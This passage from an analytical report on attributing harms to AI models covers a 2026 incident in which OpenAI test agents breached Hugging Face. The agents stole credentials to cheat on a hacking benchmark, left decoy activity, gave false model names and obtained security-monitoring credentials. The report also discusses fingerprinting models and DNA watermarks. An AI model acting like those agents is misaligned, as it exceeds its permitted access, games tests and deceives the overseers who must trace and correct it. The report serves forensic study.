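The catch-all hypothesis covers explanations that investigators have not listed, and it matters most when they reason by elimination. Suppose they give four suspects, including model X, a probability of 20% each and leave 20% for the catch-all. They then rule out the other three suspects. If the evidence against those three has no bearing on unlisted explanations, X and the catch-all are still equally probable, at 50% each. Had the investigators forgotten the catch-all, X would have looked certain to be responsible, and a strike would have seemed justified.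 Sridharan finds this gap in the elimination method that courts accept in poisoning cases, where the expert works through the plausible causes of an illness but cannot rule out a rare one.

ODNI requires analysts to identify and assess plausible alternatives, which should shrink the catch-all if done conscientiously but can't eliminate it. A court may be able to accept that, because it often has only two parties to choose between. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, reads the preponderance standard as a ratio of probabilities instead of an absolute threshold of 50%. In the earlier example, a ratio test between the model and the criminal gang alone would find against the model, by 8 to 3. An official who is about to destroy something needs the model's overall probability of being responsible, 47%, which allows for the catch-all.

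No formula determines how much probability to give the catch-all. Investigators could check how often the true source of past attacks was missing from the first list of suspects, but AI systems have little such history. It is even harder to estimate how probable the evidence would be under an explanation nobody has thought of. The 47% in the example depends on a guess that unlisted sources would leave the command sequence 10% of the time.

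Instead of guessing how likely unlisted sources are to leave that sequence, investigators can consider the whole range of possibilities. If those sources would never leave it, the probability that the model is responsible is 73%, and if they always would, it is 11%. Both figures are above the 2% that the pause requires and below the 80% that the strike requires, so neither decision depends on the guess. To justify the strike, investigators would need evidence at least 36 times more probable if the model was responsible than if anything else was, including causes they have not thought of.

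## Digital evidence that ties an attack to a model

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems. It could describe what the attacker had done but could not identify the attacker. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. Between the two announcements, the companies compared some credentials, an outside account and the name of a server. Because the source is now known, the case shows how much an investigator who did not know it could have inferred from each piece of evidence.

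### What Hugging Face could tell on 16 July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous agent system. The company recorded more than 17,000 events from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and the attacker kept moving its control channel between public services. Few human teams could work like that, so the pattern was good evidence of an agent. The agents also appeared to use a harness built for security research. A harness is the software that gives a model tools and instructions and carries out its commands.

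None of this identified the model. Hugging Face named two possibilities, both of them models an outsider can obtain. One was a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers, that somebody had jailbroken, or tricked into ignoring its safeguards. The other was an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. The attack actually came from a set of models being tested inside OpenAI, which had switched off some safeguards to measure how well the models could attack computer systems. An investigator who ruled out every hosted service on the market would have wrongly blamed an open-weight model.

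The attacker's choice of targets was a better clue. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction by Hugging Face, which found that the attacker accessed no customer content except five datasets. Their names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym and CyberGym, two benchmarks of hacking ability. An ordinary thief has little use for the answers to an AI benchmark, so the targets pointed to someone whose agents were taking the test, which could have been any company that ran the benchmark.

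### The matches of 20 July

According to its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity around Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted to supply its agents with software packages. Staff traced the activity to agents taking the ExploitGym test. The alert concerned OpenAI's own network, and at the time nothing connected it with Hugging Face.

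The investigators then examined a file that the agents had stored with an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The file led them to a single account there that the agents had used to store data and tools. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the account's files and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. It also said that its investigation had found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

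By themselves, the two credentials showed that OpenAI's agents had held secrets that Hugging Face's intruder had also taken. Working Hugging Face credentials were publicly available, which weakens this evidence. One OpenAI agent found 14 of them on 10 July in a public dataset, where a criminal could also have found them. Agents in an unrelated OpenAI workload had used six others in May, and OpenAI has no evidence linking that use to the intrusion. Hugging Face was also replacing some credentials as a precaution, so a cancelled credential had not necessarily been stolen. OpenAI treats the match as showing only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident.

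The match on the outside account was more specific, because two unrelated attackers have no obvious reason to keep their files in the same stranger's account. But the account's login details had also leaked, and OpenAI's agents had found them in a public archive, where another intruder could have found them too.

Only the hostname match pointed to OpenAI by name, but a hostname identifies a machine and doesn't show who is using it. A hostile group might have broken into OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face from there, or planted the name to mislead investigators.

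The combination is much stronger because an unrelated attacker would have to match OpenAI's agents by chance several times over. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 1% chance before the matches that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and that they were 20 times as likely as an unrelated attacker to produce the credential match, 50 times as likely to produce the account match and 100 times as likely to produce the hostname match. The credential match alone would raise the probability to 17%, the account match alone to 34% and the hostname match alone to 50%. All three together would raise it to 99.9%, because the ratios multiply to 100,000.

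That overstates the case because the two matches are not independent. The credentials were among the files in the outside account, so anyone who got into it could have found them. If the investigators ignored the credentials, the ratio would fall to 5,000, and the probability would still be 98%.

An intruder working from inside OpenAI's network could have produced all three matches as easily as the agents could. If that explanation had a prior probability of 0.1%, it would now have a probability of about 9%, and the probability that the agents were responsible would drop to about 89%. Investigators needed OpenAI's records of what its agents had been doing to tell the two explanations apart, because more matches of the same kind would fit both equally well.

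The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that OpenAI and Hugging Face first gave materially different public accounts of the route into Hugging Face. This difference could have raised doubts about whether they were describing the same attack. OpenAI's August report includes both routes in a single campaign.

### Dates that differ

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's customer enquiry to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does. Willison compiled the timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Time zones may explain the difference, since OpenAI's table of events uses UTC, and an evening in California falls on the next day in UTC.

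The two companies also date the attack differently. Hugging Face's reconstruction runs from 9 to 13 July because it includes the agents' activity on an outside sandbox that they used as a base, while OpenAI gives 11–13 July for the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems alone. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face also corrected the campaign's duration after publishing its reconstruction.

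None of these differences changes who was responsible, but investigators comparing two companies' logs need times far more precise than the day. California is seven hours behind UTC in July, and if investigators didn't correct for that, a request could appear to reach its target before it left its source.

### From the company to the model

In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed "pre-release model". A week later it described the second model as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. Anyone who had read only the first description could reasonably have suspected that the unnamed model was OpenAI's next product.

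The August report attributes most of the intrusion to the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did much less. One used an exposed credential to create a repository, one repeated a technique that had already worked for another agent, and two read rows from restricted datasets. On this account, the intrusion would very likely have succeeded without GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was probably not a but-for cause. The test version of GPT-5.6 Sol also ran with reduced safeguards, so its behaviour does not show what the version available to customers would have done.

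The matches that led investigators to OpenAI did little to help them tell its models apart, because the agents had shared credentials and methods with each other, using Artifactory as a message board. One of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents read restricted rows with a credential it found there. A victim who sees the same credential twice cannot tell whether one model used it both times or two models used it once each. To identify the model, an investigator has to know which one was running in each test.

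An investigator who relied only on shared keys could also have wrongly counted a third OpenAI model among those involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. On 19 July, agents running that model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of Artifactory. But the last recorded activity in the intrusion was six days earlier, and OpenAI lists only the other two models as participants.

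Identifying every relevant checkpoint can be even harder. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family had stopped, but on 29 July they found another checkpoint from that family still in use.

### Ranking the evidence

For the question of which model carried out an attack, the main kinds of digital evidence rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

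| Evidence | What it can identify | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | The checkpoint, the customer or test that used it, and the time | The provider can withhold, edit or delete them |
| Agent transcripts | The agent's instructions and actions, and often its model | Whoever controls the machine can alter them |
| Credentials and infrastructure | An operator, or a group of agents | They may be leaked, shared or planted |
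| Behavioural style | The most similar of the known models | The real source may not be among the known models |
| A model's explanation of itself | Very little without other evidence | The model may give a false name or reason |

Provider logs come first because they can connect a request directly to a checkpoint. But if somebody downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, no provider keeps logs.

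Transcripts can fill that gap when investigators can get them. In OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Gruber and Hilgert studied, session records can include the model and provider in use, and old copies of the configuration file may survive a change of settings. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks identified the model (DeepSeek) and the harness (Hermes Agent) used in one campaign because the attacker had accidentally left session logs and configuration files exposed. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox and matched them with its own platform logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions.

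Credentials and infrastructure rank higher when the question is who operated the agents. They led investigators to OpenAI before anyone outside the company knew which models were involved.

### Behavioural style

The victim of an attack usually sees only its effects, so researchers have tried to identify models from their behavior. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built fake services that offer an attacking agent something useful, such as access keys. To get the keys, the agent must write a short text, such as a log entry explaining a planned change to a system. A program breaks the text into fragments of two to five characters, gives more weight to the distinctive ones, compares the result with samples from known models, and picks the closest match.

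The services also ask the agent to name its model. The program uses that name if it seems genuine and otherwise relies on style. This combined method picked the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time, so the figure does not measure style alone. In a separate test, the researchers correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs, using mechanical clues such as how long the harness waits before it abandons a slow command.

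Another method, Trace, needs only the commands an agent types, which a victim is more likely to have. Pasquini and colleagues report that it identified the right model family in 98% of sessions, but the tests covered only seven candidate models and one scenario.

These accuracy figures apply only when the responsible model is among the candidates. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was not available outside OpenAI, so outsiders would have had no samples of its writing. A program that always chooses the closest match would have chosen the wrong model.

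Suppose investigators give 15 known models an equal share of an 80% prior probability and leave 20% for unlisted ones. The program is right 90% of the time for the listed models and spreads its errors evenly among them. It names model X. If an unlisted model would be equally likely to resemble any of the 15, the probability that X is responsible is 72%. If the most plausible unlisted model is a close relative of X, which the program would mistake for X half the time, the probability is only 31%. (All of these figures except the 90% are invented.)

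Writing style can still narrow a list of suspected models or show that two attacks probably have the same source. It is also harder to disguise than the name a model gives. When the researchers told six models to give false names, the names became unreliable, but the writing style still helped identify the models.

### What a model says about itself

In the same experiments, agents used at least one false name in 32% of runs. Most of the false names were retired models, companies or placeholders. Thirteen of the 15 models at some point used the name of an old version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An agent running xAI's Grok 4.6 used 69 different identifiers in a single run. Both the first and the last were for OpenAI's GPT-4o, so an investigator relying on either would have blamed the wrong company.

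The mistakes follow a pattern, so investigators can correct for some of them. Accepting the first name an agent gave identified the right model in 76% of runs. Accepting the first name not on a list of common false names raised this to 89%. That improvement holds only if the attacker did not tell the agent to hide its identity.

A model's account of why it acted deserves even less weight, because there may be no log entry to check it against. Sardianos and colleagues would keep such an account in the record but would not use it to support any claim about causes. It may still contain a lead worth checking, such as a file name. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and the choice of datasets supports that conclusion regardless of what the agents wrote about their aims.

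### How access affects confidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe three levels of access, one for each investigator in their hypothetical case of the financial assistant. The supplier has white-box access to the model, its training data and the system that produced it. The advisory firm has grey-box access to logs, prompts, stored documents and records of tool use. The regulator has black-box access and can see only inputs, outputs and timing.

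The supplier traces the harmful recommendations to tampered training examples and can report that cause with high confidence.

The firm finds that a suspicious document in the assistant's store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that the transaction checks ran as configured. These results weaken two rival explanations but do not establish the true one, so the firm has medium confidence in its finding.

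The regulator builds an imitation of the model and shows that the recommendations are systematic, but it cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the inputs people gave it. The supplier has since updated the model, so the regulator cannot test the version that did the harm. The regulator has low confidence in its conclusion.

These grades are judgements, not measured success rates. Methods for tracing behaviour to training data are approximate even with white-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not yet tested their procedure on a set of real investigations.

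The Hugging Face case also shows that sometimes no single party has the best access to all the evidence. OpenAI could examine its models but not Hugging Face's systems, while Hugging Face had records of the intrusion but could not examine the models. Hugging Face could be highly confident on its own that autonomous agents were responsible, but the companies had to combine their evidence to identify the agents as OpenAI's. The finding that the research model did most of the work in the intrusion rests mainly on OpenAI's records, so an outsider who cannot inspect those records should be less confident in it than OpenAI is.

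Some of the evidence disappears quickly. A model's working memory may be overwritten within a single request, and the full text given to the model survives only if somebody logged it. Weights and training data last much longer, but they usually remain with the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore advise investigators to collect the shortest-lived evidence first, even if more durable evidence would be more informative.

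Providers could reduce the regulator's problem with the updated model by keeping a verifiable, timestamped link between each output and the model version that produced it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this model version attestation and regard it as a missing forensic tool. Without it, a regulator investigating an incident may examine a different version from the one involved.

### Planted evidence

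An attacker who expects an investigation can leave false clues. The best-known example is Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Security researchers soon found similarities to earlier attacks, but some pointed to North Korea, others to China or Russia.

One clue that seemed particularly strong was the Rich header, a hidden block of data in many Windows programs that records which tools were used to build them. The header in part of Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one in software by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky then noticed that the header indicated tools from the 1990s, while the rest of the program contained traces of much newer ones. Somebody had copied the header to incriminate Lazarus. In October 2020, the United States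 charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence agency over a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer.

A rare clue can be weak evidence if it is easy to copy. Suppose, for illustration, that a header always appears in a certain group's programs and appears by chance in only 1 in 1,000 of other attackers' programs. The likelihood ratio is 1,000. If 5% of other attackers would deliberately copy the header, the ratio falls to about 20. Investigators therefore need to ask how rare a clue is, how hard it would be to fake, and who would have a reason to fake it.

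Most of the evidence that might identify an AI system is easy to fake. An attacker can tell an agent to claim to be a rival model, run it in a popular harness, or ask it to imitate another model's writing. The attack on Hugging Face included decoy activity, which the company's analysts had to separate from the actions that did damage.

A clue can mislead even if nobody intended it to. The outside sandbox that the agents used was labelled CyberGym, which could have drawn suspicion to that benchmark's maintainers. Dubach recounts that an unknown third party had set up and labelled the sandbox, and that it had a feature missing from the real CyberGym software. As with Olympic Destroyer, the label did not fit the rest of the evidence.

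The matches between OpenAI and Hugging Face would have been harder to fake, because they appeared in both companies' records. An outsider could have planted OpenAI's hostname in Hugging Face's systems, but to produce the whole pattern, they would also have had to put the credentials into an account that OpenAI's agents were using and make OpenAI's logs show that the agents had put them there.

### When the developer holds the logs

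The most informative logs often belong to a company that could be harmed by their contents. Hugging Face had OpenAI's hostname, but it could not find out by itself which tests OpenAI had been running or which models those tests used.

The public had to wait for those details. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists the company was still investigating. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared the 23 pages the victim had published with OpenAI's brief update. OpenAI's full report followed in August. Such a delay may be innocent, but in the meantime outsiders who had to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol was safe to use could not check the evidence. Outside reviews can help, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood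 Research, carried one out.

The agents could also tamper with the records. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. This does not show that they altered any logs, but the risk of tampering means investigators need at least one set of records that the suspected system cannot access.

Sardianos and colleagues propose creating such records before an incident occurs. Separate software would log every request to a model, use of a tool and message between agents, and would number each entry so that a missing one would leave a gap. The company would continuously publish a short digital fingerprint of the log, which would not reveal its contents. If a court later ordered the company to disclose the log, anyone could check whether the disclosed version matched the fingerprint. The check would expose changes made after the fingerprint was published,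 but not actions the software had never recorded.

They also propose four levels of evidence, labelled E0 to E3. An ordinary reconstruction from logs is E0, which is enough only to suggest hypotheses. A sealed and complete record is E1 and can support a description of what happened. Claiming causation requires E2, for which investigators must rerun the events and show that removing the suspected cause makes the harm less likely. Naming a responsible party requires E3, which adds independent records from separate organisations.

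On a strict reading, an investigation that started from ordinary company logs would never get beyond E0, even if two companies' records agreed and one company admitted responsibility. That seems too demanding for emergency decisions, since the Hugging Face matches would count for no more than an unsupported theory. But the requirement for independent records points to a weakness in the last step of the attribution. Hugging Face's records help confirm that OpenAI's agents were responsible, though they do much less to confirm how OpenAI divides the responsibility between GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a prototype it has withdrawn.

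## Biological evidence that ties a threat to a model

OpenAI and Hugging Face could connect the July intrusion to OpenAI's agents within days because both companies had computer records to compare. An outbreak instead leaves sick people and possibly a sample of what infected them. Investigators can read the DNA in the sample, but *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that a sequence carries no record of whether it came from an organism, a design process or a generative model. Most of the evidence that might lead to an AI system therefore has to come from sources other than the DNA.

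### Five claims in one

Anyone who says that model X was behind an outbreak is making at least five claims. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Probability if the claims above are true | Probability that every claim so far is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event was not natural | The pattern of early cases, samples from animals | 90% | 90% |
| Somebody engineered the pathogen or released it on purpose | The genome, a letter or a device | 90% | 81% |
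| A particular laboratory or person did it | Comparison samples, purchases, witnesses | 80% | 65% |
| An AI system contributed | Account records, design files | 70% | 45% |
| The system was model X | The provider's logs | 80% | 36% |

The accusation as a whole is more likely to be false than true, even though each claim looks well supported by itself. Even if every claim had a probability of 95%, the probability that all of them are true would be only 77%, below the 80% threshold for the hypothetical data centre strike.

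The multiplication is valid only if each probability is conditional on the claims before it. The 80% is the chance that this laboratory was responsible, assuming that somebody engineered or released the pathogen. Without that assumption, the chance is 65%. An investigator who multiplied 65% by the earlier 81% would count the same doubts twice and get 53%.

The claims are also easy to confuse. If a worker catches a natural virus from a laboratory's freezer, the outbreak is not natural, even though nobody engineered the virus or deliberately released it. "Contributed" may only mean that the model corrected the grammar in a research proposal, so the model could fail the but-for test even if all five claims are true.

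Investigators can establish the claims in any order. If police found a file on a suspect's computer that matched the pathogen's genome, along with the conversation in which a model helped produce it, that one discovery would support all five claims. Without such a discovery, they have to build the case from separate pieces of evidence. The investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters shows how hard that can be, even with ample time and money.

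### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The letters were enough to establish the first two claims, because someone must have put the spores in the envelopes, but the FBI still had to find out whose spores they were.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* (2011) describes how the FBI tried to trace the anthrax spores to their source. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which came from a cow that died in Texas in 1981. The US Army's infectious disease institute, USAMRIID, had received the strain and shared it with laboratories around the world, so identifying the strain did not show which laboratory the spores came from. Nobody had genetically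 engineered the spores, so there were no modifications to trace either.

When scientists grew the spores on plates, however, some of the colonies looked different from the rest. The scientists traced these differences to mutations and developed tests for four of them. Meanwhile, the FBI collected samples of the Ames strain from the laboratories it knew had the strain, 15 in the United States and three abroad. Of 1,059 usable samples, eight contained all four mutations. According to the Justice Department, the only complete matches came from a flask of spores labelled RMR-1029 at USAMRIID and from cultures grown from it.

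Bruce Ivins was the scientist in charge of the flask. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that he had carried out the attacks alone and closed the case. The FBI had earlier suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who was innocent. Ivins had died in 2008, so no jury weighed the evidence against him.

The Justice Department maintained that the science had conclusively identified RMR-1029 as the parent of the spores in the letters. The National Research Council found the genetic results consistent with that conclusion but judged that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

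One reason was that the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility investigators had not rigorously explored. The collection of samples also had weaknesses. The instructions to laboratories were too vague to ensure that they all prepared their samples the same way, some samples had an unknown history, and the FBI could not be sure it had found every laboratory with the strain. It also had not checked the material from all four letters for all four mutations.

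A calculation with invented numbers shows why independent mutation matters. Suppose that before the tests there was a 10% chance that the spores came from RMR-1029 or its descendants, which would always show all four mutations. If an unrelated culture would show all four only 0.1% of the time, the match raises the probability to 99%. If an unrelated culture would show them 5% of the time, because the same mutations tend to recur, the match raises it to only 69%. The FBI could not tell from its samples which rate was closer to the truth, because stored cultures may differ from one grown for an attack.

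Tracing the spores to the flask would not have identified the culprit anyway. The flask was not the immediate source of the material in the letters, so somebody must have grown at least one more batch. If 100 people had access to the flask or to cultures grown from it (again an invented figure), the genetics would not distinguish between them. The National Research Council could not say how much skill the work had required, and its estimate of the time needed ran from two or three days to several months. The case against Ivins therefore depended on ordinary detective work, which the Council did not review. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the panel thought the FBI had overstated the science but did not contradict the FBI's conclusion about Ivins.

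Samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax gave inconsistent signs of DNA from the Ames strain. The National Research Council learned of the samples only at the end of its study and asked for a fuller review.

The investigation was also slow. The FBI did not link the letters to RMR-1029 until 2007, partly because its scientists had to develop the tests as they went along. Sequencing has since become far quicker and cheaper, but a modern laboratory would still need comparison samples that someone had already collected.

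### The origin of COVID-19

US intelligence agencies have struggled to establish even the first claim for COVID-19. In 2021, ODNI reported that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought, with low confidence, that the first human infection had probably come from an animal. The FBI thought, with moderate confidence, that a laboratory accident was more likely, and three other agencies could not decide. By 2023 the Department of Energy had also come to favour a laboratory accident, with low confidence and for different reasons from the FBI's.

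In January 2025, the CIA, which had been undecided, said with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. It added that both remained plausible. That left five bodies leaning towards a natural origin, three towards a laboratory and one undecided.

Treating the agencies' opinions as votes would be a mistake. The agencies share much of their evidence, so the fifth opinion adds less than the first. "More likely" could mean anything from 51% upwards, and of the bodies that took a side, only the FBI had more than low confidence. But none of the agencies thinks anybody developed the virus as a weapon, and by 2023 almost all of them thought nobody had genetically engineered it.

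Doubt about whether an event was natural limits confidence in any accusation that depends on an unnatural origin. If the first probability in the table were 50% instead of 90%, the chance that model X was responsible would fall from 36% to 20%. No such accusation could then be more than 50% likely to be true, however good the evidence about the model.

### Recognising who designed a sequence

If someone engineered a pathogen, its DNA may hold clues to who did it. Genetic engineers can usually achieve the same result in several ways, and their choices depend on their training, habits and resources. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* calls the sum of these choices a "methodological signature". Nielsen and Voigt (2018) observed in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA* that often no single feature identifies the laboratory. A laboratory may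 use only common parts and methods but combine them in a way that few others do.

Nielsen and Voigt trained a neural network to recognise such combinations in plasmids, small loops of DNA that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The plasmids came from Addgene, a repository laboratories use to share them. Given a new plasmid, the network named the correct laboratory 48% of the time, and its top ten guesses included the correct one 70% of the time.

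Accuracy then improved quickly. Alley, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, trained a program on recurring fragments of DNA and a few facts about each plasmid, such as the temperature at which its host grows. The program's top prediction was the correct lab 70% of the time, and the correct lab was among its top ten predictions 85% of the time. Wang, Kille and colleagues (2021), in *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment*, compared sequences directly and reached 76% for the top prediction and 85% for the top ten. Their method can also show which stretches of DNA led to the match, so an expert can check them.

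The best results come from a public competition that 299 teams entered in 2020. *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod et al., 2021) reports that the winning team's first guess was the correct laboratory 82% of the time, and its first ten guesses included the correct laboratory 95% of the time. Averaging the four prizewinners' predictions raised the accuracy of the first guess to 83%.

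These programs may be more useful for eliminating suspects than for accusing one. To be 95% sure of including the right laboratory, an investigator using the winning program would need to list only 11 of the 1,314 categories. But to be 99% sure, the investigator would need to list 177, even with the combined program.

An investigator who wants to combine a program's output with other evidence also needs its stated probabilities to be accurate. Answers given a 90% probability should be right nine times in ten. Alley and colleagues adjusted their program until its probabilities were off by an average of 1.6 percentage points. For three of the four prizewinners in the competition, the average error was 23.5 points, partly because the rules rewarded good rankings and did not penalise false certainty. An investigator should therefore trust the rankings from such programs more than the percentages.

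All these figures come from a much easier task than a real investigation. Every plasmid in the tests came from a laboratory that had openly deposited its work, which Crook and colleagues call a highly simplified form of the problem. A laboratory that had never shared anything would be missing from the list. About two thirds of the laboratories that had shared work had deposited fewer than ten plasmids, so the competition grouped these laboratories into one category, "Unknown Engineered". If there were a 50% chance that the culprit was in the database under its own name, and the program always named a laboratory, an accuracy of 82% would fall to 41%.

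Alley and colleagues tested such a case by designing a plasmid from parts from two known laboratories, as an outsider might. Their program assigned a probability of about 35% to "Unknown Engineered", about 3% to one of the source laboratories and 0.3% to the other. This was a reasonable result for an unknown designer's work, but it would not have helped identify the designer. The program was more useful when given short stretches of the plasmid, because it could then roughly identify which parts resembled each laboratory's work.

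The researchers had not tested the method on complete viral or bacterial genomes, or on sequences whose designers had tried to disguise their work. They advise investigators to rely almost entirely on human expertise when a tool is only 70% accurate. None of the programs would have helped much in the anthrax case, because there was no engineering to recognise.

AI-designed sequences are likely to make attribution harder still. The journal version of *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* reports that all the plasmids in the competition were in Addgene by July 2018, so we can learn little from the results about sequences from today's DNA-writing models. If a model makes the choices a scientist used to make, the signature may belong to the model, or to whichever laboratories' work dominated its training data. Two strangers who use the same model might produce similar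 designs, and a program trained only to identify laboratories could attribute those designs to a third party whose work happened to resemble them.

### What could point to a model

Two kinds of model could contribute to a biological threat, and they would leave different traces. A genomic language model writes DNA sequences, which might be present in the pathogen. A general assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT might instead explain a paper, analyse data or help to plan an experiment. This help leaves no trace in the DNA, so investigators would have to look for evidence of it in someone's records.

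| Trace | What it could show | Whether it exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Account records | Who asked which model for what, and when | Yes, where the provider keeps them |
| DNA synthesis orders | Who bought a sequence, though not who or what designed it | Yes, in the sellers' own files |
| Design files | How a sequence developed, and perhaps which program produced it | Only if the designer kept them and investigators can get them |
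| Watermark in the DNA | Which secret key marked the sequence, and so which model probably wrote it | Only in research so far |
| Style of an unmarked sequence | A resemblance to a known model's output | Unproven as a way to identify a model |

Investigators could use synthesis orders more easily if they could search them all in one place. Provatas and colleagues mention a proposal to store synthetic gene sequences and the details of their manufacture in repositories that officials would consult only in emergencies. Investigators could then quickly trace a sample to a customer, but they would still need the customer's files or account records to learn whether a model had been involved.

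A watermark could tie DNA directly to the model that wrote it. Provatas and colleagues added SynthID, a watermark designed for text, to two small genomic models that write DNA six letters at a time. At each step, a secret key and the preceding 24 letters determine a string of 30 ones and zeros for every six-letter block the model might write next. The software then favours blocks with more ones. Nobody without the key would notice a pattern, but someone with it can recalculate the ones and zeros and count them. Marked DNA gives more ones than the roughly half expected from unmarked DNA.

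An investigator does not know where the model's contribution starts, which of the two strands it was written on, or how to divide it into blocks of six, so the detector tries every possibility. For a sequence of 3,456 letters, that means testing 16,136 overlapping windows. With so many windows, some will contain a surplus of ones by luck, so the detector raises an alarm only if a window's surplus would arise by chance less than about once in 1.6 million times.

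In the main test, the detector found all 3,088 marked sequences from each model, even after the researchers had changed, added or removed a single letter. With 95% confidence, the false alarm rate for ordinary sequences was no higher than 0.85%. If that limit holds, a detected mark has a likelihood ratio of at least 118, enough to raise a prior probability of 1% to 54%. The real ratio may be much higher, because the test was too small to measure a very low false alarm rate.

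*Securing the Language of Life* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents two other watermarks, DNAMark and CentralMark. Several three-letter "words" of DNA can specify the same building block of a protein, so DNAMark's software can leave a mark by choosing between them without altering the protein. CentralMark leaves a pattern that also survives in the protein. Both scored above 0.85 on F1, a measure that combines the share of marked sequences that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. If both shares were exactly 85% and half the test sequences carried a mark, the likelihood ratio would be less than 6, which is useful for sorting sequences but weak evidence for an accusation. *GenoTrace* (2026), another watermarking study, mentions FoldMark, which puts its mark in a protein's structure.

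None of this work shows that watermarks would help against a determined attacker. Provatas and colleagues made their changes at random and did not test an attacker who could consult the detector or had stolen the key. They also did not make any of the DNA, so they do not know whether the marked sequences would work in a cell. More fundamentally, a watermark can identify a model only if its developer chose to add one, and anyone running an open-weight model privately can leave it out. The absence of a mark is therefore very weak evidence that no model was involved.

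For now, account records are the best evidence that a model helped with biological work. An Anthropic report is the first detailed public description of what these records contain.

### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could help develop biological weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the institutions' names, the countries and many scientific details.

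| Subject | What the records establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A request for help with a grant application for work to enhance the virus, which Anthropic's safeguards blocked, and later help with editing research outputs | The purpose of the work, the results of any experiments, and what other models contributed |
| Avian influenza | Thousands of messages over several weeks about planning studies and analysing data | Whether the planned experiments took place |
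| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A complete grant application, which Claude drafted in about an hour | Whether anybody funded or carried out the project |
| Venoms | A catalogue of venom molecules and a program for improving them, with medicines as the stated goal | Whether anybody made the molecules, or wanted them for anything else |
| Toxins | Computer redesign of toxins, and progress reports that were vague at the researcher's request | Why the researcher wanted the reports to be vague, and whether any laboratory work followed |

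The records are strong evidence of use because they show Anthropic which model answered, when, and what it wrote. In the influenza case, Anthropic knows that the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weaker models, because safeguards blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic read the messages and judged the uplift to be limited and mostly clerical, but nobody compared the researcher's progress with what it would have been without Claude.

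Anthropic is much less certain about who the users were and what they did offline. The smallpox-family application came through an account shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. In the influenza case, Anthropic infers from the labels on data files that the research group probably had physical samples of the virus. It describes the project as very early-stage but also treats it as evidence of active laboratory programmes, and the file labels are fairly weak evidence of such programmes.

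Intent is the hardest thing to judge. Work that makes a virus more dangerous can also help scientists design vaccines or recognise a natural threat early. Anthropic was suspicious of the chikungunya project partly because a military research institute would carry it out, and of several users because they had concealed their location. But Anthropic does not offer its services in the regions where they were, so an ordinary scientist there would also have had to conceal their location to use Claude. Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". When it checked 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

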